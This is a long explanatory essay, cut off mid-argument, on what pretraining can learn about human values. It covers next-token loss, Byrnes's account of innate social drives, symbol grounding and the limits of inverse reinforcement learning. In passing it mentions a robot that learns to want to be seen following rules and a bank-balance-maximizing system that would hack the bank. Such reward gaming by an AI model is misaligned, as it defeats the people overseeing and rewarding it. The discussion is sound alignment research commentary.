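# What Language-Model Pretraining Can and Cannot Learn About Human Values

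## What human values are made of and what pretraining learns from

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Before it becomes an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT, it goes through pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. People express much of what they care about in that writing, which includes laws, prayers, advice columns, novels and arguments about housework. Some researchers therefore hope to copy human values into machines by letting them learn from human data, so that nobody has to write the values down. Whether that can work depends on what human values are made of and how much of that appears in text.

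### Predicting the next token

Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position in a document, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as an example. After the first four words, "jumps" should have the highest probability of about 32,000 candidates. After "jumps", the target is "over", and so on to the end of the sentence.

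The training procedure scores these predictions with a loss, the average of minus the log probability of the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for "jumps" adds 0.69 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and a probability of 1 adds nothing. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the same quantity as the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the distribution of the training text. The loss is therefore lowest when the probability the model gives each continuation of a passage matches how often writers continue it that way.

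The formula has no term for truth, goodness or feeling. If a forum post begins "The baby woke again at four and I felt", the target is the word the poster typed next, which might be "exhausted", "nothing" or, if the poster was hiding how they felt, "blessed". The model learns value information, meaning any information that narrows down what people value, only to the extent that it improves predictions like this one.

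That could still be a lot. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a short story completed by a version of Claude that had only been pretrained. In the story, Linda wants her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David has secretly been after the same job for months and writes her a lukewarm reference. Marks et al. argue that a model can't produce such a continuation without modeling what Linda and David each believe and want.

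Pretraining text is an uneven sample of humanity. In *The Third Ambition*, Neuman and Coleman (2026) list books, news, legal opinions, religious writings and online discussions among its contents, and find in it patterns of moral disagreement and emotional expression as well as of language. But it leans towards Western, industrialized and English-language sources, and includes very little from oral traditions. People also no longer write all of it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, describes a flagship model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining data are synthetic, which means that software generated them, for instance as rewritten documents or worked solutions. The models that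 generate such text learned to write from people, so it still derives indirectly from human writing.

### Base models and assistants

A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that base models treat an instruction as text to complete rather than as a command. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

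Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually start by training it on examples of instructions and good responses. Then people or other models compare outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated outputs more probable. Some methods skip the second model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. Where software can check the result, as in much of mathematics and programming, the check can replace the rating. Pretraining is still a much larger stage than post-training, and it took most of the computing in the K2-Horizon project.

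Post-training makes it harder to tell what a model learned from pretraining. A chatbot's considerate views on child-rearing could come from either stage, and Neuman and Coleman warn that fine-tuning can reshape or hide the cultural patterns that a base model picked up. Still, post-training seems to modify the base model rather than rebuild it. Marks and colleagues point to work in which the internal features that researchers identified in a base model typically carried over to its post-trained version. Assistants can therefore provide evidence about pretraining, but it needs more careful interpretation than evidence from base models.

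### Where a person's values come from

Innate drives, such as hunger, pain and the pull towards a caregiver, are inborn brain mechanisms that make some states rewarding or aversive before anyone has taught a child anything. Together, they compute the person's reward function, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule that turns an agent's situation into a reward signal. Learned values, such as keeping kosher or never crossing a picket line, are distinct from the reward function. They are what the person cares about after decades of living, and they are not encoded in genes.

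Rigoli and Lennon (2025), in *Cultural Incentive Learning*, explain how an outcome that starts with a value of zero comes to be valued as an end. They first separate means from ends. A child may know that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9, which is knowledge about means. The child also assigns each outcome a numerical value as an end, say 10 for the chocolate and 0 for standing in the kitchen. Rigoli and Lennon call the whole set of these values the reward function, which is broader than the innate reward function because it includes learned ends.

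Repeatedly pairing a cue with a reward can make people and animals value the cue for itself. In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats the sugar together with lithium chloride, which makes animals associate a food with sickness and avoid it. Later, the rats repeatedly pressed a lever that produced the cue but no food. Since the rats no longer liked the sugar, Rigoli and Lennon conclude that the cue had become an end in itself. Pairing can also work through observation. Children who had only watched other children see a cue and then get a reward were later more likely to act to produce the cue than children who had seen neither.

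People can also acquire values through imitation. Three- to five-year-olds performed no better on a task when a correct response earned them a plastic disc. After they watched other children receive discs, the reward did improve their performance. They had apparently inferred that discs were worth having and adopted the goal of getting them. *Value Internalization* (2024) addresses the related question of how reward from other people can produce motives that persist without it, as when someone takes pride in work that nobody is watching.

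Culture largely determines which things are paired in a child's experience and whom the child can imitate. Rigoli and Lennon's running example is the medieval French serf, who learned to value obedience from the local lord's punishments. They also consider tales, myths and rumors important sources of second-hand pairing, and cite Little Red Riding Hood as a tale that conveyed the value of being shrewd.

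That last point bears on language models because a tale is text. But the tale works on a child who already finds the idea of being eaten frightening, so the words only need to supply the pairing. A small version of the puzzle about pretraining is what a system without that fear gets from the same words.

### Four things a model could capture

A model might hold some parts of human values and lack others. Four are worth keeping apart:

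1. Verdicts and norms: what people call right, wrong, admirable or shameful, along with their reasons.
2. Reactions: the mapping from situations to what people feel and do in them.
3. Drive machinery: the mechanisms that generate those reactions and change them over a life.
4. Control of action: the part values play in determining what an agent does, as opposed to what it can describe.

Suppose an infant's crying wakes a parent at three in the morning.

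Many norms apply when a baby cries at night. Newborns need feeding, parenting manuals disagree about whether leaving a baby to cry is sensible or cruel, and it is the father's turn to get up. Such norms strongly affect who gets out of bed. Aarhus University's *Myth busted* describes an experiment with 142 adults without children, in which women were about 14 percent more likely than men to wake to whisper-level sounds, both of babies crying and of ordinary alarms. At higher volumes there was no significant difference. Yet when 117 first-time parents in Denmark logged their nighttime care for a week, mothers were three times as likely as fathers to provide it. The researchers' modeling ruled out hearing as the explanation, and they point instead to breastfeeding and to who takes parental leave first.

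The reaction to the crying varies less from place to place. In *Neurobiology of culturally common maternal responses to infant cry*, Bornstein, Putnick and colleagues (2017) observed 684 first-time mothers in 11 countries. When their babies cried, the mothers tended to pick them up and talk to them. They were unlikely to kiss, distract, feed or change them, and the countries hardly differed. A model that had captured human reactions would predict this pattern. It would also predict details such as the jolt and tenderness a parent feels, the resentment at being woken a fourth time, and the much weaker reaction to the same sound from the flat next door.

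The reaction comes from brain processes that the parent can't inspect. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* found that the brains of adults who were not parents responded differently to infant and adult cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds, which is perhaps a sign of something inborn. Jamieson and Kohl (2026) review the more detailed evidence, most of it from rodents, in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*. The medial preoptic area, a region of the hypothalamus, acts as a hub for parental care. According to a longstanding model, it engages the brain's dopamine system, which makes being near the young rewarding. Female rats will press a lever to get to pups, and in some experiments they have pressed more for pups than for cocaine.

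Experience and pregnancy can also change this machinery. Pups' distress calls can be unpleasant to a female mouse that has never mated, but repeated contact with pups weakens the pathway behind the aversion. Hunger can make such a female neglect or attack pups, but food deprivation did not produce attacks in females that were already used to them. *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, 2023) traced how the hormones estradiol and progesterone act on one group of neurons in the mouse hub, and found that the neurons' responses to pups stayed stronger and more selective afterwards. Innate reactions are therefore not necessarily fixed, since part of what is inborn is a set of rules for how reactions change. It is uncertain how much of what is known about these circuits in mice holds for people, although Jamieson and Kohl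 note that infant cues engage the corresponding reward regions in human mothers.

The difference between capturing people's reactions and capturing the machinery behind them matters when conditions change. A long list of situations and reactions may be enough to predict what parents do at three in the morning. A working model of the machinery would also predict what a parent would do if a drug blocked one of the hormones, or in a way of life that nobody has written about yet. A complete mapping from situations to reactions seems to give all the same answers if "situation" includes a person's whole bodily history. But no collection of text contains a complete mapping, and much of the dispute over pretraining is about how well a partial one generalizes.

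A parent who hears their infant crying gets up. A neighbor who hears it through the wall might know every norm, predict the parent's reaction exactly, and be an expert on the hypothalamus, yet go back to sleep. For a model to have values in the sense that the parent has them and the neighbor doesn't, its representation of the infant's distress would have to guide its own behavior. Whether knowledge of values ever brings that with it is a separate dispute.

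### Several senses of "human values"

Researchers use "human values" for any of these four things, often without saying which. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define the term. Researchers tend to use preferences as a stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) traces this habit to rational choice theory and argues that preferences are not basic enough to fill that role. A more immediate problem for studying what pretraining learns is that a record of someone choosing one answer over another doesn't show whether they were, for example, applying a norm or having a gut reaction.

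So when one researcher says that language models already understand human values and another denies it, both could be right. The first may mean that a model gives the verdicts most people would give, and the second may mean that nothing inside it works like hunger or attachment.

Clearer terms would not settle everything, though. People who agreed to talk only about the drive machinery could still differ over whether text holds enough evidence to reconstruct it, and over whether a machine needs anything of the kind in order to value what people value. The substantive question is which of the four parts pretraining can learn from text, and how well. There are four main answers:

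- Text passes on culture but leaves out the drives that made people care about it, a view that builds on the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's division of the brain (which Adam Marblestone explains in the magazine Asterisk) into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers the learning.
- Text cannot settle what people feel or want, because the same words fit several different accounts of their inner lives equally well.
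- Text records what the drives produce, in such quantity and variety that a good enough predictor has to model how they work.
- Human values are mostly made of language in the first place, so that text leaves out much less than the talk of drives suggests.

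## The view that text passes on culture but not the drives

Steven Byrnes thinks that every human motivation traces back to a small, mostly inborn part of the brain. Adam Marblestone has taken up his idea and argues that AI researchers have neglected what that part does. Marblestone runs Convergent Research and once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team, according to a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Neither man writes mainly about language models. But if they are right about the brain, there is reason to expect pretraining to leave something out, because text contains much of what people came to care about but not the brain mechanisms that made them care.

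### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, a 2022 series that he was still revising in January 2026, Byrnes calls the two parts the learning subsystem and the steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 percent of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Early in life its outputs are useless to the animal, perhaps random twitches, but they become useful as experience adjusts billions or trillions of connections. Everything a person learns about the world, from faces to mortgage rates, is stored there.

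The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that attaches a particular form if the taxpayer lives in California. The rules in the steering subsystem evolved, and they are just as specific. One produces goosebumps when the body is cold. Another responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reducing growth, fertility and sensitivity to pain. Some rules produce behavior directly. For example, mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird, and makes them run. Other rules send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem, and those rules make up the innate drives.

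A squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex probably run similar learning algorithms. Byrnes argues that squirrels get good at burying nuts and people get good at office politics mainly because their cortices receive different rewards, much as one program can learn either chess or Go depending on what its designers reward.

In Asterisk, Marblestone applies this to modern AI, which he says has three main ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. Researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored training signals much less. Brains have a great variety of training signals. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come far too late for a young animal to learn from, so animals also get earlier rewards for warmth, play, exploration and company. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the structure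 where it learns associations. Pretraining, by comparison, applies one rule to every token.

The anatomical evidence comes largely from atlases of the mouse brain that classify cells by which genes are active in them. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons but mostly repeat the same few types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many distinct types. They argue that evolution enlarges the learning subsystem by copying modules and the steering subsystem by adding special-purpose circuits. But they credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea, so their reading of the atlases isn't independent support for his view. It is also unclear how many of those circuits relate to values, since functions such as swallowing without choking need specialized circuits too. They also cite more relevant case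 reports, in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus made people feel despair, shame and extreme generosity.

This division differs from the old theory of a "reptilian brain" with a rational one on top, which Byrnes calls rubbish. He argues that both subsystems go back at least half a billion years, and he traces compassion, curiosity and the sense of justice to the steering subsystem, along with hunger. Someone who gives up a career to nurse a parent is following innate drives as much as someone who eats when hungry, though far more learning lies between the drive and the action.

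### How an inborn reaction attaches to a learned concept

Marblestone imagines embarrassing himself in front of a scientist he admires. He would feel shame, and in Byrnes's theory the steering subsystem would produce the negative reward behind it. But the steering subsystem contains no representation of "scientist" or "admire". Those concepts are patterns of activity in the cortex that formed during Marblestone's lifetime. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons will carry them, so it can't simply wire those neurons to a shame response. The same difficulty arises for other learned concepts, such as debt, popularity and soy sauce.

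What the genome can build is crude detectors. The brainstem has its own visual processing, separate from the visual cortex, which picks up simple patterns of shape and motion. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, to connect such detectors to learned concepts. There may be hundreds or thousands of them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) he uses fear of spiders to explain how they work:

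1. A brainstem detector responds to something small and skittering, and the steering subsystem produces a jolt of arousal.
2. The detector also forces attention onto the spider, so that the cortex stops daydreaming and represents what is in front of the person.
3. A predictor takes the activity of the cortex as its input and learns to predict the jolt.
4. From then on, the concept of a spider can be enough. If someone says there is one behind you, the predictor responds, and its output can set off the jolt.

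It matters that the last step produces a real punishment and not just an expectation of one. Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, asks what would happen if a spider were punishing only while visible. The learning subsystem would soon learn that closing one's eyes ends the punishment. Because the predictors feed into the reward itself, people can find a situation bad just by thinking about it.

If this is roughly right, a sentence about a spider frightens a reader because the reader's brain spent years learning to predict an inborn signal. A language model is trained on the same sentence, very often followed by the word "frightened", but it has never received that signal.

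### Sympathy and approval

The problem is harder for other people's feelings, because no simple pattern of shape and motion indicates that a friend is disappointed. Byrnes's solution is the most original and most speculative part of his theory.

Suppose a woman notices that her colleague Zoe looks miserable. Inborn detectors for faces and voices switch on a signal that means, roughly, that she is thinking about another person. For a fraction of a second, this signal disconnects the part of her cortex that models bodily feelings from her own body, so it instead models feelings that fit what she is attending to, Zoe's misery. Predictors that learned from the woman's own feelings now respond to Zoe's. The steering subsystem therefore receives signals that there is displeasure and that it belongs to someone else, even though it has no access to the concept of Zoe.

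A further circuit would turn this into a reward. Byrnes describes it in words and diagrams, but it comes to roughly this:

reward ≈ importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

Importance is how much seems to be at stake in dealing with that person. Friendliness is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and apparent pleasure is negative when the person seems to be suffering. So a friend's suffering is punishing, an enemy's suffering is rewarding, and the suffering of someone who seems unimportant has little effect.

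Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" for the part of this reward that depends on whether friends and admired people seem happy or unhappy. He uses it to explain compassion, the wish to relieve suffering, and much of the appeal of general principles, such as that no sentient being should suffer. It also explains some worse behavior. If a friend's distress is unpleasant, a person can end the unpleasantness by helping, but also by looking away or by coming to see the sufferer as an enemy, as barely a person, or as someone who is really doing fine. People can also feel sympathy for things that don't need it, such as a teddy bear, in Byrnes's example.

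Approval Reward is the part that comes from whether friends and people we admire seem pleased or displeased with us. Byrnes doesn't think it needs its own circuit. When Zoe makes eye contact with someone, she is thinking about that person just when that person's brain is most responsive to how she feels. The same circuit therefore often rewards people for being liked.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025), Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people follow norms, seek credit, avoid blame and shun rule-breakers. He also uses it to explain why they take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching, since imagining a friend's approval is already slightly rewarding. On this account, someone who saves for three months to buy a car is mostly feeling good about their thrift the same day, rather than enduring hardship now for pleasure later. Byrnes contrasts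 this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever it visibly follows a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following rules, which is a different and more worrying motive.

Approval Reward is the clearest example of what it would mean for text to pass on culture without the drives. It doesn't favor any particular norm, so a child among people who admire piety and a child among people who admire wit would acquire different values through the same circuit. The circuit explains why each child is motivated to adopt the local norms, but the norms themselves come from the culture, much of which is written down.

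The philosopher Carruthers takes a similar view in *Innateness in Mind*. He describes human nature as "culture-enabling", with inborn emotional mechanisms that let people quickly pick up the values around them. By "innate" he means only "unlearned", and he warns against reading it as "unalterable". For example, people are born disliking bitter tastes but can learn to enjoy them.

### The argument about pretraining

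Applied to language models, the argument goes as follows:

1. People's learned values come from innate drives acting, over a lifetime, on what they experience and what their culture teaches them.
2. Text records concepts, norms and reasons, along with a great deal about what people do and say they feel.
3. Pretraining adjusts a network only to predict that text. Nothing in the next-token loss supplies a hunger signal or an aversion to a friend's distress.
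4. So a base model acquires the concepts and the records of conduct, but not the machinery that made those things matter to people.
5. Whatever depends on that machinery, a base model either lacks or has only as an imitation.

The third step is easy to check against the loss formula, which penalizes a poor prediction of "funeral" exactly as much as an equally poor prediction of "Tuesday", even though the writer's brain treated the two words very differently.

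Byrnes argues that the social drives matter even if a model knows all the norms. He has known sociopaths who could work out what was honorable or just well enough to pass a quiz on it, but who weren't motivated by it. He also imagines telling someone that they ought to put pebbles in their ears because their ears don't have any pebbles in them yet. No further fact about ears will help until it connects with something the person already finds appealing or unappealing. Byrnes thinks moral reasons also depend on something that already motivates the person, and that the social drives provide this motivation. His acquaintance with a few sociopaths is thin evidence about their brains, but it does illustrate that a person can know a norm without caring about it, which is the possibility his argument relies on.

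Neither Byrnes nor Marblestone makes the whole argument. Byrnes accepts that language models often behave as if they had Approval Reward, which he attributes to their imitation of people. Researchers disagree about whether such behavior will break down as models get more powerful. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level general intelligence. Marblestone concedes in Asterisk that if large language models turn out not to need a brain-like design, there is little to learn about AI safety from Byrnes's model. Chen and Macosko come closest to making the whole argument. They liken language models to the learning subsystem alone, and note that developers add the goals afterwards through reinforcement learning from human ratings, with nothing like an animal's many opposing drives.

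The fourth step is the weakest. The loss has no term for beliefs either, yet Marks and colleagues argued that a model can't continue the story of Linda and David without representing what each of them believes. A network might likewise build something that works like David's rivalry with Linda because it helps predict the letter he writes. A defender can reply that representing David's rivalry isn't the same as feeling it, just as the neighbor who hears the baby through the wall can represent the parent's alarm and go back to sleep. This reply is good support for the claim that base models don't care, but much weaker support for the claim that they contain no working model of the drives.

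The size of the genome limits how much inborn information the text could be missing. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, which at 2 bits each is less than 800 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with drives. This is far smaller than the trillions of tokens in training text, although a small set of rules can still determine what a very large brain learns to want.

### Whether developers could add the drives by hand

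Even if the innate drives are simple, they may be hard to write by hand, because a short specification can still be hard to find. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers who argue that AI is easy to control, emphasized how simple the drives are. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, agreed that they are simple compared with a large trained network, but couldn't see why that mattered when nobody knows what they are.

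Still, simplicity does make a search easier, and developers have advantages in searching. They can rerun an experiment on an AI as often as they like. They can also look inside a trained network for its concept of distress and attach a reward to it, whereas the genome has to work without any information about where a concept will be. Natural selection also arrived at the human drives by blind trial and error, which suggests that a fairly wide range of reward functions would work. But the range can't be too wide. Sociopaths grow up in the same cultures as everyone else, and if Byrnes is right about them, a difference in a few social drives is enough to produce someone who doesn't care about other people.

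Byrnes has other reasons for doubt. The circuits behind altruism may be "a frightfully complicated mess", he writes in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*. An agent that learns by reinforcement will have no Approval Reward unless programmers put it in the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Even an exact copy of the human circuits might work differently in a machine that doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. The drives that are easy to program are often bad ones. A reward for increasing a bank balance is easy to write and would work until the system became capable enough to hack the bank.

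Adding the drives by hand may become possible, but no one can do it today. Whether or not it works, the proposal doesn't count against the view that text leaves the drives out, because anyone who plans to add them already accepts that pretraining didn't supply them.

### How speculative the neuroscience is

Byrnes is more confident in some parts of his theory than in others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he calls the division into two subsystems "rock-solid", and he is equally sure of the crude detectors and the predictors. He feels "pretty good" about the mechanism for reading other people's feelings. He considers the circuit behind compassion and spite more speculative and expects his version to be oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the brain the friend-or-enemy signal might be.

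In June 2026 he put a notice at the top of *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, an earlier attempt at some of the same questions, saying that very little of it still seemed worth reading. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks testing it properly would take very large brain-mapping projects and several years.

Animal studies support parts of this account. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard, which identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the animal to seek company. He also describes how young songbirds learn to sing. Their dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned, as Byrnes's explanation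 of shame and pride requires, although matching a tune is very different from having a sense of justice.

The argument about pretraining would hold even if most of these details were wrong. It depends only on the assumption that people have some inborn signals that make things matter to them, which hardly anyone disputes. Carruthers thinks even philosophers who trace all knowledge to experience should accept that people have distinct inborn systems for emotion and motivation.

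How much of morality is missing from text depends on which values come from inborn drives. If compassion and the wish for approval come from dedicated circuits, as Byrnes believes, text lacks the source of the values that people most want to copy into machines. If the inborn signals mostly concern food, pain and company, and experience and culture build the rest, the gap is much smaller. Beren Millidge, who also links this picture of the brain to AI alignment, leans toward the second view and holds that human values are largely made of language.

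## The argument that text cannot settle what people feel or want

Even if Millidge is right that language makes up most of what people value, a machine that learns from text still has to infer what the writers felt and wanted. There are two arguments that no amount of text can settle this. The first, about meaning, is that a system that has only encountered words has nothing outside them to connect "grief" to. The second, about inference, is that what people say and do fits many different accounts of what they want, which would be a problem even for a reader who had felt everything. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but a good reply to one may not answer the other.

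### Words that lead only to other words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word they look up leads only to more words they don't know. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though they could use what they know about language and the world, as codebreakers do with ancient scripts. He thinks someone learning Chinese this way as a first language would never succeed, because they would have no such knowledge to use.

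Grounding is the connection between words and something other than words, such as perception, action or bodily feeling. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system that only manipulates symbols could acquire grounding.

Harnad proposes grounding a basic stock of words in the senses and building the rest by description. A child learns which visible features reliably separate horses from donkeys, and attaches the name "horse" to that category. The child can then use grounded words to learn new ones from definitions of the form "an X is a Y that is Z". The scheme fits feelings quite well. Someone who has felt pleasure and can recognize a misfortune can learn "schadenfreude" from a one-line definition, but the same definition only gives more words to someone who has never felt anything pleasant. Harnad allows that some basic categories may be innate, and innate drives would be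 the obvious grounding for "hunger" and "pain".

He was arguing against an older kind of AI, which followed explicit rules for combining symbols. He didn't count neural networks as symbol systems, and he thought they might be good at learning the sensory categories. Since a language model is a neural network, his argument doesn't automatically apply to it. But the networks he had in mind would learn from sensory input, while a base model trained only on text receives only tokens. Mollo and Millière discuss the dictionary problem for such models in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The title refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that networks use to represent words.

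### The octopus on the cable

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They separate the form of language, its marks and sounds, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to convey. They argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, people had already argued about this claim on Twitter in 2018.

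In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands and knows no English taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander answers the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It handles small talk well. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends over the instructions and asks what the other thinks. The octopus has no idea what a coconut is, though it may still pass with vague praise. Finally, a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus can't give a useful answer.

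The octopus would probably have replied more convincingly to news that the islander's brother had drowned than to the request for help with the bear, because people console each other in fairly fixed phrases. Sympathetic words are therefore weak evidence that a system understands grief.

The bear story hasn't held up as a prediction about behavior. The octopus had only two people's messages to learn from, whereas a language model is trained on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, and current assistants give usable advice about survival and bear attacks. The claim about meaning still stands, because Bender and Koller define meaning so that no amount of successful prediction guarantees it. But this makes the claim less useful to anyone who wants to copy values into a machine. If a system could give all the right answers about grief without any grasp of meaning, then knowing that it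 lacks this grasp doesn't help predict which answers it will get wrong.

### Emotion words and the body

According to theories of grounded cognition, people understand words partly by reactivating the experiences that go with them, which a reader without a body would lack. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) give the example of "coffee". On this view, understanding the word involves the drink's look, taste and smell as well as the words that usually appear near it. They cite brain studies in which words with strong visual associations activated visual areas.

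For emotion words, the important sense is interoception, which detects the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, nausea or hunger. If these theories are right, someone who reads "dread" partly recreates a tight stomach and a fast pulse. A language model has neither, so it would lack part of the word's meaning.

Lee and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the newest from 2024, on 3,611 English words. The models rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each word evoked sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception, following the same instructions people had received. Although none of the models had ever sensed a taste, a smell or a heartbeat, the two larger models' ratings agreed strongly with people's. These two models still tended to attribute words to too many senses and sometimes relied on loose associations.

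This doesn't refute grounded cognition. Lee and colleagues point out that people can also answer such questions partly from knowledge of language, so a model may match their ratings without any grounding. But matching them still requires information about which words go with which bodily sensations, and text evidently contains much of it.

### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, try to explain how a model without grounding can produce so much sensible text. They distinguish three ways in which people ground their words: by perceiving and handling things, through reliable channels of information that lead back to things, and by taking part in a community whose members can ask each other for reasons. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow, and can defend the statement if a reader objects. Because many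 such people describe the same world, their words form patterns that mirror it, and a model learns those patterns. On their account, the model gets round the grounding problem without solving it, because it uses text that people have already grounded but has no grounding of its own.

Floridi and colleagues consider several objections. Piantadosi and Hill argue that meaning lies in how a system's internal states relate to each other, in which case a model could have it. Floridi and colleagues reply that in people these relations depend on experience and shared norms. Mollo and Millière suggest that some of a model's internal states may come to refer to things in the world, perhaps because human feedback gives them that function, or in limited cases through pretraining alone. Floridi and colleagues answer that any such connection is second-hand. The philosopher Guy Dove adds that human thought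 is also only partly grounded, since people use language to think about things they have never perceived.

Their standard for grounding excludes even a robot that handles objects and learns from its own sensors, on the grounds that the robot processes digital representations and doesn't experience anything. A human brain also processes signals, in the form of nerve impulses, so the difference they care about must be experience itself. They may be right that models have none, but evidence about what text contains can't settle that.

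Floridi and colleagues grant that writers' grounded lives leave patterns in their text, which matters more for value information. If so, a model can learn a lot about what grief does to people without having grieved. This second-hand knowledge could cover both the norms around grief and people's reactions to it. The grounding argument is a problem for such knowledge only where writers leave something out because they expect readers to supply it from their own feelings. For example, a letter complaining about a noisy neighbor rarely explains why losing sleep is bad. The arguments about meaning don't establish how much writers leave out in this way, which is an empirical question.

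### One behavior, many possible rewards

One can accept that a model understands every word and still make the argument about inference. The argument starts from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), an early paper in the field, describes the central difficulty, which is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behavior optimal. They call this degeneracy.

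An agent's policy, written π, is its complete rule for what to do, so that π(s) is the action it takes in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The policy is optimal if

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every situation s and every action a.

A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so the condition always holds. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for an agent with no preferences. Ng and Russell therefore favor the reward function that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule of thumb is sensible, but the behavior doesn't show that it is correct.

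A parent who gets up at three in the morning may want the baby to be comfortable, the house to be quiet or the other parent to be impressed. All three motives lead to the same behavior on ordinary nights, so people who only need to predict those nights can ignore the difference. In other circumstances, the behavior would differ. A parent who wants quiet would go back to sleep with a good pair of earplugs, and one who wants to impress would go back to sleep if the other parent were away.

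Economists care about it because they often need to predict what people will do under conditions that have never existed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past sales couldn't directly show how a cut would affect the Danish economy. Researchers had to infer car buyers' preferences and then simulate other tax rates.

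*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers an agent that chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. If the agent faces 10 situations with 3 possible actions in each, its reward function consists of 30 numbers. Its behavior reveals only 2 independent numbers per situation, because the probabilities of the 3 actions must add up to 1. Behavior therefore provides 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 of the 30 in the reward function undetermined.

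Cao and colleagues also show how to remove this ambiguity. An observer who sees the same agent in a second environment that differs enough from the first can determine its reward function up to a constant added to every reward, which doesn't affect the agent's choices. This is encouraging for pretraining, since people write about what they do in a very wide range of circumstances. But the method requires knowing the formula that links what an agent wants to what it chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes only that an agent is learning to act well over time can generally recover the action it prefers in each situation, but nothing more about its preferences. With a stronger assumption about how the agent chooses, the observer can estimate the rest.

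### Separating wants from mistakes

Nobody knows the formula for people. They put off things they want to do, misjudge risks and forget, and much of this is systematic enough that it doesn't average out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore ask what happens if an observer has to infer the wants and the mistakes together. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains everything that turns wants into behavior, including skill, bias and limited memory. Given R, it produces a policy, so a pair (p, R) fits a person's actual policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann then prove that:

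For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

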